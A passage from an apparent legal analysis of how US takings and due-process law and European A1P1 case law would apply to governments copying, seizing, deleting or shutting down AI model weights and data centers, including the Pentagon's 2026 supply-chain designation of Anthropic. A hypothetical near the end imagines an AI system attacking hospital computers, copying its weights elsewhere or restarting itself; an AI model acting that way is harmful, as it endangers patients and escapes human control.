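As with inspectors, Congress could weaken that claim by making a deposited copy a condition of a license to run powerful models. In *Horne* the government argued that the growers had chosen to enter the raisin market. The Court replied that selling produce is a basic use of property, unlike selling hazardous chemicals, where the government may require sellers to disclose information as a condition of sale. The government could plausibly compare a model that can break into computer networks to a hazardous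 chemical, but it would have more trouble making that comparison for a model that answers customer complaints.

A developer would have the hardest time winning compensation for a copy of its weights that officials seal and never run. In *Monsanto*, the EPA already held the company's data, and the Court found a potential taking only in disclosing the data or using them to evaluate a competitor's application. The developer could cite *Cedar Point*, the union-organizer case, and argue that the government had appropriated its right to keep others out. But even if that argument succeeded, the developer would struggle to prove much loss.

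If an agency started running the model for its own work, the developer's case would be much stronger, because the government would have acquired something it could use, as it did when it ran the coal mines.

### Weights held as evidence

A prosecutor with a warrant can often hold property for years without paying for it. The Federal Circuit's *AmeriSource Corporation v. United States* (2008), the case about the expired drugs, involved $150,826 worth of drugs that a wholesaler still owned because the pharmacy that ordered them had not paid. The wholesaler asked for them back and suggested that prosecutors keep a sample. Prosecutors replied that they planned to present all the drugs at trial and would return them before they expired, but they did neither.

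The court held that property seized to enforce the criminal law is not taken for "public use", a phrase it interpreted more narrowly than its everyday meaning. It conceded that the result might seem unfair, but held that the owner's innocence was irrelevant as long as the property had a "tenable connection" to the crime.

The Federal Circuit also rejected a claim over a seized laptop in *Kam-Almaz v. United States* (2012). In 2006 an immigration agent at Dulles Airport seized a disaster-relief worker's laptop for review. The government kept it for about ten weeks, during which the hard drive failed. The owner claimed $469,480 for lost contracts and replacement costs, according to Justia's summary, and recovered nothing. Judge Pauline Newman objected in dissent that the ruling denied any remedy to a man nobody had accused of wrongdoing.

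Companies that keep their servers in someone else's building face the same risk. In April 2009 the FBI seized equipment from a Dallas data center while investigating a telephone fraud. One customer, Liquid Motors, managed online inventory for car dealers and could not operate without its servers. It was not a suspect, and it asked a federal judge to order the servers returned. In *Liquid Motors v. Lynd* (2009), he refused because the FBI had probable cause to think the servers held evidence. The company relied on the constitutional limits on searches and did not ask for compensation, but under *AmeriSource* a takings claim would probably have failed too.

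The Federal Circuit's *Jenkins v. United States* (2023) later set a limit. Drug investigators had seized two cars, which a storage lot sold after their owner pleaded guilty. The court reaffirmed that the government owes nothing for holding property while it is needed for a criminal case. Once that need ends, however, the police power no longer protects the government from a takings claim. The court sent the case back for more fact-finding and did not award the owner compensation.

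An owner who wants property back during a criminal case can file a motion under Rule 41(g) of the criminal procedure rules, which lets a judge weigh the owner's needs against the prosecution's. The drug wholesaler lost its motion partly because its drugs had been mixed with other companies' and it could not identify its own. A developer can identify its weights, and investigators can return an exact copy without weakening their case. A judge would have little reason to deny the motion unless the model itself was the danger.

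### One copy, two purposes

The government had different purposes in *Valancourt* and *AmeriSource*, which seem to conflict because in both it obtained or demanded private property to serve the public. The Library of Congress wanted books for its collection, while the prosecutors wanted the drugs only as evidence.

Under that distinction, the government could copy a model without paying at first and still owe compensation later. If FBI agents copied weights under a warrant in a hacking case, the government would owe nothing while the case lasted. If a defense agency then began using the copy to find flaws in enemy networks, the government would be using the property for its own ends, and the warrant would not cover that use. After the case ended, the government would have to return or delete the copy, or find another justification for keeping it.

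The distinction also gives officials a reason to begin with a criminal investigation, since the government owes nothing for a copy made under a warrant. A civil shutdown order would give them less protection. *AmeriSource* also suggests, more broadly, that an owner has no claim whenever the government uses a power other than eminent domain. Taken literally, that would exempt nearly every safety order from compensation, but the Federal Circuit did not accept such a broad exemption in *TrinCo*, which concerned timber burned to stop a wildfire.

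### Preservation and deletion

A duty to preserve model weights, like the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, leaves the weights with their owner. A developer that may still run the model loses almost nothing, since storage costs perhaps $100 a month. If the developer is also barred from running the model, the order restricts use, and a court would apply the Penn Central test.

The order's wording could change that result. In *Horne*, the government had taken the raisins even though some stayed on private premises, because packers held them for the government's account. An order to keep a model idle until officials decide whether they want it would run the same risk as the wartime silk freeze. An order that ends with a safety review would carry less of that risk.

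A deletion order is harsher because it permanently destroys the model. But the developer usually still has its training data and code, and could train a replacement unless the order forbids that too. In 2021, for example, the photo company Everalbum agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos. Because Everalbum agreed, no court had to consider compensation.

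A company that contested such an order might face the reasoning of *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). A federal rule had classified bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost continuously, as illegal machine guns. Owners who had destroyed theirs sued for compensation, accepting for the purposes of the suit that the rule was valid. The lower court dismissed the claim under the police power. The Federal Circuit affirmed on the narrower ground that the owners' title had always been subject to the older statute banning machine guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in a different case, that the statute did not cover bump stocks.

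If a ban on dangerous models already existed when a developer trained its model, the government could therefore argue that the developer never had a right to keep a prohibited model. That argument would be much weaker if Congress passed the ban afterwards.

The government's position is strongest when possession is plainly illegal. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit denied compensation for weapons parts that customs officials had destroyed, even though the criminal charges had been dismissed. Export Law Blog's *Seized Weapons "Contraband" Despite Arms Export Act Charges Dismissal* (2012) explained that the parts were still contraband because the importer lacked the necessary license.

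If officials delete weights in an emergency without a statutory ban, they would have to rely on the necessity defense and explain why they could not have filed an encrypted copy under seal with a court.

### Pricing a model that will soon be out of date

The U.S. Supreme Court normally values property as of the date of the taking. That date matters a great deal for model weights because a better model may appear within months and reduce their value.

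Suppose a developer has spent $100 million training a model, which it serves from the example facility. The model earns $10 million a month after running costs, and this will fall to zero in equal monthly steps over a year as rivals improve. Its remaining earnings total $65 million, before any discount for risk. A buyer would pay at most that, and less if it could train an equally good model more cheaply. The developer cannot claim the $100 million it spent, because the model is not worth that much.

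| What the government does | Developer's loss | Probable award |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the only copy today and uses it | $65 million | Up to $65 million |
| Takes the only copy in six months and uses it | $17.5 million | Up to $17.5 million |
| Copies the weights and seals the copy | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
| Publishes the weights today | Up to $65 million | Up to $65 million if a court finds a taking |
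| Orders the model off for six months | $47.5 million | Probably nothing |
| Holds the only copy as evidence for a year | $65 million | Nothing |

The model loses 73 percent of its value during the six-month order, even though the developer gets its weights back intact. The chips would lose only 10 percent of their useful life in that time. The drug wholesaler had the same problem because its drugs had an expiry date.

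A model that is too dangerous to run is also hard to price. If nobody may lawfully run it, no lawful buyer would pay much for it. In 1950 the Supreme Court held that a company whose pepper the army had requisitioned during World War II could recover only the legal ceiling price, although the company had hoped to hold the pepper until prices rose. In the same way, a general ban that already applied when the government seized a model could reduce the award to almost nothing.

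The developer would have a better argument if one order both banned and seized the model, because courts usually ignore a fall in value caused by the government's plan to acquire the property. It could also try to prove what the model would earn with safeguards added, or how much a lawful research laboratory would pay for it. A defense agency might pay more than anyone, but that would not help much, because in 1949 the Court refused to count the increase in a tugboat's price caused by the government's wartime demand.

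### Weights under A1P1

The European Court of Human Rights settled in *Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007) that A1P1 protects intellectual property. Anheuser-Busch had applied to register Budweiser as a trademark in Portugal, and a Czech brewery objected. The Court held that even the application was a possession, because it already had commercial value. Anheuser-Busch still lost, because the Portuguese courts had decided a dispute between two private companies under national law and their decision was not arbitrary.

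Weights would probably count as possessions too, though the Court has not decided the point. A government might argue that trade secrets are not full intellectual property, because European Union law protects them against theft and misuse but does not make them an exclusive right. That argument would probably fail, because A1P1 covers the established clientele of a professional practice, which is not an exclusive right either.

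How the interference is classified would hurt the developer more. In 1990 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, treated a compulsory patent license as a control of use. A state that copied weights and left the developer the original could cite that decision. The decision would help less if the state paid nothing, since patent owners normally receive royalties under a compulsory license. If the state took the only copy for its own use, the developer could argue that this was a deprivation and claim payment.

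The leading case on dangerous goods is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). British authorities seized and destroyed hundreds of copies of a schoolbook that the courts found obscene, along with the matrix used to print it. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, relying on a principle common to European legal systems that a state may destroy items whose use has been lawfully judged illicit and dangerous. Model weights resemble the matrix more than the books, because anyone who has them can run the model again anywhere.

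An innocent owner can lose property in the same way. In *AGOSI v. United Kingdom* (1986), a German company sold gold coins to men who paid with a bad check and tried to smuggle the coins into Britain. Customs kept the coins, and the Court found no violation because the company could ask for them back and challenge a refusal in court. By the same reasoning, a developer whose customer misused its model could lose its weights without compensation if it had a similar chance to object.

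In *Handyside*, however, magistrates heard the publisher before the authorities permanently destroyed anything. A minister who had weights deleted based on a forecast, without a hearing or a finding that the model was unlawful, could not rely on that precedent.

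## Notice and a hearing: the Ralls wind farm and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In the United States, an owner can claim a right to a hearing under the due process clause even if the order is not a taking. An operator that would get no compensation for a 30-day closure may still have a right to learn why the government ordered it and to argue that officials are wrong.

Officials who want to avoid a hearing often say that national security leaves no time for one or that the evidence is secret. The leading case on those claims, Ralls, is about four wind farms in Oregon. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fought the Pentagon over similar claims in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

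### Four wind farms near a Navy range

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation bought four companies that other developers had set up to build wind farms in north-central Oregon. Two Chinese nationals owned Ralls, which planned to install turbines made by an affiliated Chinese company, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. The sites lay in or near airspace that the Navy used for bombing practice.

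The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Buyers could choose whether to notify the committee, and Ralls did so only after the sale. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. On September 28, 2012, President Obama prohibited the purchase and ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met the committee's staff and answered their questions, but the government had not disclosed the evidence it was relying on.

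The trial judge dismissed the due process claim, reasoning that Ralls had no constitutionally protected property right because it had known the president could undo the purchase and had passed up the chance to seek approval in advance. The D.C. Circuit reversed in July 2014. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson (2014), writing for the court, held that Ralls owned the companies under state law from the day the sale closed, and that the risk of a later veto did not make its ownership provisional. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but she did not read that bar as covering a constitutional complaint about how he had reached it.

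The government therefore had to notify Ralls of the action, show it the unclassified evidence behind the action and give it a chance to rebut that evidence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) described this as the first time an American appeals court had required the government to disclose any of its evidence in such a review.

Investing after governments began discussing shutdowns may weaken a data center operator's takings claim, but under *Ralls* the operator does not lose its right to a hearing.

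The court did not give Ralls the classified evidence or review the president's judgment that the purchase was dangerous. It also left his order in force while the government supplied the missing process, so the president could have read Ralls's reply and made the same decision.

Ralls and the government settled in late 2015, three years after the president's order. According to the company, Ralls would sell the four projects to a buyer of its choosing, the government would drop its suit to enforce the order, and CFIUS would clear Ralls's other American wind projects. The court victory improved Ralls's bargaining position, but the company did not keep the wind farms.

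### How much process the government owes

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process an owner should get. George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials reviewed his file, told him by letter that he seemed able to work and invited him to reply. He replied in writing, but they stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that they should have held an oral hearing first.

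The Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. how much the decision matters to the person it affects
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk
3. what the extra safeguards would cost the government, including any harm from delay

Eldridge lost because the evidence was mostly doctors' reports, which officials could judge on paper, and because he could have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won.

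A data center operator has a stronger case on the first factor, because nobody would repay the $3 million the example facility loses each day. The second factor depends largely on the kind of evidence. If officials have only an internet address, a phone call to the operator might reveal that they have the wrong building. The government has to win on the third factor by showing what might happen while it waited for an answer.

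### When officials may act first

The emergency exception lets the government take or close property first and hear the owner afterwards. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had rotted, and demanded that the company hand them over to be destroyed. The company replied that the poultry would keep in cold storage for three months, which left ample time for a hearing. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that legislators could largely decide whether a hearing must be held before unfit food is destroyed. The owner could sue the inspectors afterwards, and they would have to prove that the food had been bad.

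A government lawyer would cite this case to defend destroying chips that were already switched off. The case would probably carry less weight today, because the Court relied on the possibility of suing the inspectors afterward, and federal employees' immunity now mostly rules out such suits.

In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a yacht without notice to its owner, partly because an owner who has warning can move a yacht, hide it or destroy it. Puerto Rican police had found marijuana on the yacht, which a leasing company had rented out. The company learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the boat.

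In 1993 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to a house in Hawaii that the government had seized over a drug offense more than four years old. It held that the owner should have had notice and a hearing before the seizure, because a house cannot be moved.

Both precedents are relevant to a data center. The building and its 50,000 chips would be very hard to hide overnight, but the model weights are more like the yacht, since a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Officials who fear that someone will copy a model out of the building have a good reason to cut the connection before they explain themselves, but that does not give them a reason to take over the building before doing so.

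The closest precedent for a shutdown order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). A 1977 statute required federal inspectors to stop a strip mine at once if they found an immediate danger to the public or a significant, imminent environmental harm. Mine operators objected that inspectors could close mines without first holding a hearing, and that some orders had turned out to be mistaken. The Supreme Court replied that some mistakes occur in any program, and that the statute's standards for when to act were specific enough. To correct mistakes quickly, the statute let an operator request temporary relief, which the government had to grant or deny within five days. An operator whose request was denied could go to court. An order also expired after 30 days unless the government had held a hearing at or near the mine.

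### How soon the hearing must follow

The Court has never set one deadline, but two cases about suspended workers show the range. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but that its law violated due process because it did not ensure a hearing before the 15 days ran out. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators suspended a bank president who was facing criminal charges. The Court accepted a possible 90-day wait for a decision, in part because a grand jury had already found probable cause against him.

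An operator under a 30-day shutdown order is in much the same position as the trainer, because a hearing on day 31 would be worthless. The operator also has a better argument than the banker did, unless an independent body reviewed the evidence before the shutdown.

### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those two. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

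At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon issued the formal designations in early March under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary keep risky suppliers out of sensitive military systems and limit what he discloses about his reasons. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency with an urgent national-security reason may act first and provide the notice and chance to respond later. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received the notice under the second statute on March 4 and the determination on March 19.

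Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, because challenges under § 4713 go directly to that court. Neither is about a shutdown, since Anthropic could keep running its models, but both courts had to decide whether officials who cite national security can act before hearing from the company.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked the § 3252 designation and the two February directives, finding that the lack of notice had probably violated due process. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on the due process claim in an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

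Anthropic had no building or chips at stake, so Lin relied on its liberty interest rather than on property. Officials had publicly called the company a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and the two together amount to a loss of liberty under the due process clause. A data center operator would not need this doctrine because, like Ralls, it could point to its property.

Lin's finding on the risk of error is more useful to an operator. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after the February directives. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. Lin concluded that Anthropic could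 readily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had asked.

The government argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterwards, and that § 3252 allowed the secretary to limit disclosure. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify a later hearing, giving the example of a suspected terrorist group that might move its money before the government could freeze it. She found no emergency here, and concerns about future models were not urgent because the department decides when to install them. Nor did a need for secrecy justify the lack of notice, since the government had filed its entire record in public.

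She relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply before it acts.

Hegseth's ultimatum did not count as notice. Anthropic knew that the government disliked its contract terms, but it did not know the factual basis for calling the company a security risk. A regulator who told a data center operator to cooperate or be shut down would have the same problem.

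### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department reconsidered the designation and upheld it in June.

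The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary had not exceeded any limit in the statute or the Constitution. He noted that, by Anthropic's own account, the company builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use such restrictions to block work the department considered authorized. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling but did not think a supply-chain risk required a bad motive. Judge Henderson, who had written *Ralls*, dissented over what the statute covers.

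The majority treated the government's procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" the decision. Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the opinion this way, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The two outcomes can be reconciled. In the California case, the government relied on an unfounded claim about remote access, which a hearing would have exposed. There was less for a hearing to correct in the Washington case because the court relied on restrictions that Anthropic openly admits.

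The harmlessness test is still worrying for owners. Ralls could hardly have shown that its answer would change the president's mind, because it had not seen the evidence. An official who has announced a decision in public is also unlikely to concede that a hearing would have changed it. And in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a case about suspended schoolchildren, the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a hearing even if they would have lost it, though they may not collect more than a token dollar in damages.

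On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, while the rest of the federal government can still buy it.

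The April order matters to data center operators because a court could describe any closure as a contained financial loss to one company. Anthropic waited 28 days for a decision on its emergency motion, and the final ruling came 205 days after the March 4 notice. Delays of those lengths would cost the example facility $84 million and $615 million.

### The first night at the example facility

Suppose officials learn at 10 p.m. that one of the example facility's 200 customers is running an AI system there that is breaking into hospital computers. No court has said what officials owe an operator at each hour of such a night, so the table is an estimate based on *Mathews*, *Hodel* and *Ralls*.

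| Time since the order | What officials may probably do without a hearing | What they probably owe the operator | Operator's loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Take the whole site offline | Who is ordering it, under what law, and a number to call | Up to $125,000 |
| 6 hours | Keep the site off while they find the machines | Someone who will listen if they have the wrong building | $750,000 |
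| 24 hours | Keep the suspect machines off | A written order with reasons and the main unclassified evidence | $3 million |
| 5 days | Keep off whatever the evidence still supports | A decision on any request to reopen | $15 million |
| 30 days | Nothing further | A full hearing, held early enough to matter | $90 million |

Officials can skip advance notice on the first night because the attacks are under way and whoever controls the system could copy its weights elsewhere within the hour. Once the site is offline, they have much less excuse for refusing to take the operator's call. Listening takes a few minutes, and the operator may know which machines the customer is using.

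The emergency also justifies less of the shutdown as officials learn more. An average customer uses 250 of the site's 50,000 chips, and keeping only those off would cost the operator about $15,000 a day instead of $3 million. Once engineers have isolated the right machines, officials need a separate reason to keep the other 199 customers offline. They might have one, for instance if the system had spread through the building's network, but they would have to state it.

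Some of the evidence may be classified, and under *Ralls* the operator has no right to see that part. But officials could disclose the hospitals' records of the attack, which are probably not classified. Those records would usually be enough for the operator to check whether the traffic came from its building.

Officials should hold the hearing before they destroy the chips or delete the weights. The machines are already off, so waiting endangers nobody unless the system can restart itself. *North American Cold Storage* allowed a city to destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, but $3 billion of working chips would be worth just as much to an innocent owner after the danger had passed.

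An order based on a forecast should also come after a hearing. If experts think a model might become dangerous within months, officials have time to send the operator their evidence and read its reply. If they fear that a warning would prompt someone to copy the model, they could first forbid anyone to move or delete it, and hold the hearing on the shutdown a few days later.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act does not provide for a hearing, but the proposed AI Kill Switch Act has its own timetable for appeals. Lin held that complying with a statute does not excuse officials from due process, so they could not rely on the lack of a hearing provision in section 606(c).

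Customers would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped paying a nursing home, and its elderly residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. The developer of the suspect model has a stronger claim to a hearing if the order names its model or covers its weights, since officials would then be acting against its property too. In that case, officials should send the developer the same notice they send the operator.

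## Businesses closed by the state under the European Convention

Under Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 (A1P1), an operator can complain in a single case about both the lack of a hearing and the lack of compensation. The European Court of Human Rights, and the Commission that used to screen its cases, have heard such complaints from a meat business, a bank, an internet provider and a family grocery. In each case the state withdrew permission to trade and left the owner with whatever remained of the business. Most shutdown orders would leave a data center operator in a similar position.

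### Two properties in Stockholm

The Court first applied its fair-balance test to property in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). In 1956 the Swedish government gave the city of Stockholm a permit to expropriate 164 properties, including one owned by the Sporrong family, for a viaduct and a relief road. The city never used the permit but kept getting it extended, and a separate order stopped the family from putting up new buildings. The permit lasted 23 years and the building ban 25. A second owner, Mrs. Lönnroth, spent eight years under a permit and twelve under a ban. She tried to sell seven times, but the buyers withdrew after talking to city officials. By the late 1970s Stockholm wanted fewer cars in the center, and in 1979 the government cancelled both permits.

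The government had never become the owner, so the Court looked at whether the families had lost their property in practice. It found that they had not, because they could still use the buildings and owners of 66 other affected properties had managed to sell. It treated the building bans as a control of use. The permits were neither a loss of property nor a control of use, since they did not restrict use and were only a first step toward expropriation. The Court therefore relied on A1P1's opening sentence and asked whether Sweden had struck a fair balance. It held that the owners had borne "an individual and excessive burden". Sweden could have justified that burden only by letting them ask for shorter time limits or claim compensation, and its law allowed neither.

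Eight of the nineteen judges jointly dissented, complaining that the majority, having ruled out the article's two specific rules, felt free to weigh the interests for itself under the general rule. The Court has since extended the majority's method to the specific rules and now looks for a fair balance in almost every property case.

A government could put a data center operator in Mrs. Lönnroth's position without shutting the site down, by listing it as liable to closure and leaving the listing in place for years. Customers and lenders would react much as her buyers did. The operator would have only a weak *Penn Central* claim under US law, but under A1P1 it could argue that the government owed it either regular review of the listing or compensation.

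### A trade that ended overnight

On March 20, 1996, scientific advisers reported to the British government on BSE, or mad cow disease. Eight days later the government made it a crime, starting the next day, to sell any part of a cow's head for food. The ban ended a small trade in which family firms bought heads from slaughterhouses and cut out the meat for burgers and sausages. Nine firms, six of which had stopped trading entirely, complained in Strasbourg under the European Convention.

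In *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint from firms that a ban had put out of business. The firms had broken no rules, but the Commission classed the ban as a control of use because the government had taken none of their assets and had only restricted a dangerous material.

The Commission then considered the burden on the firms. It described protecting people from a potentially fatal disease as an interest "of the first importance". The firms still owned their premises, vehicles and tools, which they could sell or use for other kinds of meat. Six of the firms had received a total of about £430,000 for unsold stock, at 65 percent of its earlier value. The government had been much more generous to slaughterhouses and to the renderers who dispose of carcasses, but the Commission accepted its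 explanation that the beef supply could not work without them.

The firms' accountants had valued the nine businesses at about £8.9 million in total, based on expected earnings, but their net assets came to about £1.4 million. Most of the claim was therefore for future profit, which A1P1 generally does not protect. The Commission accepted that goodwill had some value, but noted that its price would always have depended on the market.

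An AI developer resembles these firms more than a data center operator does. The operator of the example facility could offer its $4.2 billion of buildings and chips to other buyers. If a ban stops a developer from selling its only model, nearly all of its loss is future income.

### Why a closure is rarely a deprivation

The Commission's reasoning in *Pinnacle* shows why owners rarely persuade the European Court of Human Rights that a closure is a deprivation. An owner whose business is closed usually still has something to use or sell, and the Court finds that property has been expropriated in fact only when almost nothing is left. The Court treated the closure of Moldova's largest internet provider as a control of use because the company still had its premises and other assets, although it soon had to sell them.

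The state's purpose can matter more than what the owner has left when the Court classifies an interference with property. Bulgaria's central bank withdrew a bank's license in 1997, which automatically put the bank into liquidation. In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the Court accepted that the license might be a possession and that the bank had lost it for good. It still classed the withdrawal as a control of use, because the loss was part of a system for regulating banks.

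That reasoning favors governments. Nearly every shutdown order would be part of a system for regulating safety, so an operator claiming a deprivation would have to show that the order went beyond regulation or left it with nothing usable. If the operator failed, the state would not need exceptional circumstances to justify paying nothing, though the operator could still win on other grounds.

### A bank that could not answer

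In March 1997, during a national banking crisis, Bulgaria's central bank declared Capital Bank insolvent. In May it barred Capital Bank from taking deposits or making loans and appointed an administrator to supervise it. On November 20 the central bank revoked Capital Bank's license and notified it by fax. The decision took effect at once, and Bulgarian law did not allow any court to review it.

The central bank then asked a court to wind Capital Bank up. Administrators whom the central bank had appointed represented Capital Bank at the hearing. They disputed the insolvency, and a public prosecutor supported them. The judges replied that they could check only whether the central bank had revoked the license. The liquidators who took over came from a list that the central bank controlled, and they did not appeal. The prosecutor did, citing a report that Capital Bank held more than $3 million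 in cash, but lost.

The European Court of Human Rights held that the closure of Capital Bank was not "lawful" under A1P1, because domestic law gave the bank no chance, before or after the closure, to challenge the finding that it was insolvent. It also held that the Bulgarian courts breached the right to a fair trial by refusing to examine that finding. The Court did not decide whether the bank had been insolvent.

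Bulgaria's best argument was that any warning might have caused a run on Capital Bank. The Court accepted that regulators in a banking crisis may have to act without notice. But the central bank had been supervising Capital Bank for more than six months, so it had time to hear the bank's side. It could have held a confidential hearing, set short deadlines, or suspended the license while it considered the bank's reply. The Bulgarian statute ruled out any procedure, even in cases that were not urgent.

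Officials who had monitored a suspect AI system for months would face the same objection if they closed a data center without warning. An AI shutdown law that barred all appeals would very likely fail at the European Court of Human Rights.

### An internet provider with the wrong address

In November 2002 Megadat.com, Moldova's largest internet provider, moved its headquarters from one of its offices to another. It told the tax authority and the company registry, but did not ask the telecommunications regulator to change the address on its licenses. The regulator learned of the move in May 2003 and did nothing. In September it gave 91 companies ten days to pay missing fees or supply missing addresses, and warned that it might otherwise suspend their licenses.

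Megadat sent in its new address within a week. On Friday, October 3, the regulator asked for more information about the company's lease and name, and on the following Monday it declared Megadat's licenses invalid without waiting for a reply. It later suspended the licenses of 59 companies that had ignored the warning, for only three months. Megadat, which had complied, was apparently the only company to lose its licenses.

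In March 2004, the state telephone company disconnected Megadat from the internet, cut the power to Megadat's equipment on its premises and offered to take over Megadat's customers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Moldova in *Megadat.com SRL v. Moldova* (2008).

The judges decided the case on fair balance, leaving open whether the regulator had acted lawfully and doubting that it had pursued any public interest. Moldova could not name anyone harmed by the old address, yet Megadat had lost its business over it. The regulator had not invited the company to the meeting that decided its case. A Moldovan court had then moved its hearing to an earlier date at the regulator's request and ruled against the company in its absence, without considering whether the penalty was excessive.

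Bad procedure therefore contributed to the state's loss in both cases, but at different stages of the Court's analysis. In *Capital Bank* the lack of any review made the closure unlawful, so the Court never weighed the burden. In *Megadat* there was some review, but it was so poor that it helped show the burden was excessive. *Megadat* matters for AI because most shutdown laws would probably give an operator some kind of hearing, and a hearing at which nobody seriously considers a milder measure could still contribute to a breach.

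### When the state has to pay

László Vékony's family ran a grocery in Sopron, Hungary, where tobacco made up about a third of sales. In September 2012 Hungary made tobacco retailing a state monopoly, to keep cigarettes away from children. About 42,000 places had sold tobacco, and the state awarded about 6,800 licenses by tender. Existing sellers had no priority. Vékony applied and learned in April 2013 that he had failed. The state gave no reasons and allowed no appeal, and the law provided no compensation. The shop had to stop selling tobacco by July 14 and closed because the rest of its trade was unprofitable.

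The Court found a breach in *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015). It classed the loss of the license as a control of use, although the loss was total and permanent. It held that Vékony had borne an excessive burden and awarded him €15,000 for the lost business.

Hungary and Britain both ended people's livelihoods to protect public health and paid them little or nothing. One difference is that Britain banned cattle-head meat for everyone, while Hungary let thousands of shops go on selling tobacco without explaining how it chose them. The European Court of Human Rights later described Hungary's tender as "on the verge of arbitrariness" and said that this, in essence, had led to the breach.

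Hungary lost again in *Könyv-Tár Kft and Others v. Hungary* (2018), after it gave schoolbook distribution to a state-owned body and private distributors lost their customers. The Court treated the customer base as a possession and found that Hungary should not have let the distributors lose it without compensation.

An AI law that banned a kind of model outright would be more like the beef ban. If the law instead licensed a few companies to run such models and closed their competitors, a competitor that was shut down could rely on the Hungarian cases, especially if officials gave it no reasons.

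### A salmon fisherman and a superyacht

British judges apply A1P1 under the Human Rights Act 1998, so an operator in Britain would not have to start in Strasbourg. It could use the article to challenge a closure under current law, or under the power over data centers that an amendment in Parliament would create. Two UK Supreme Court rulings show how widely the results vary.

In *Mott v. Environment Agency* (2018), a man held a lease to catch salmon in the Severn estuary with rows of baskets, and said he had been catching about 600 fish a year. To protect salmon stocks in the River Wye, the agency cut his limit to 30 fish in 2012 and to even fewer in the next two years, without compensating him. The court found a breach of Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1) because the limits had removed at least 95 percent of the value of his right, which made them closer to a deprivation of property than to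 an ordinary control on its use. The agency had also never considered their effect on his livelihood. But Lord Carnwath called the case exceptional, and wrote that A1P1 gives owners no general expectation of compensation for environmental controls.

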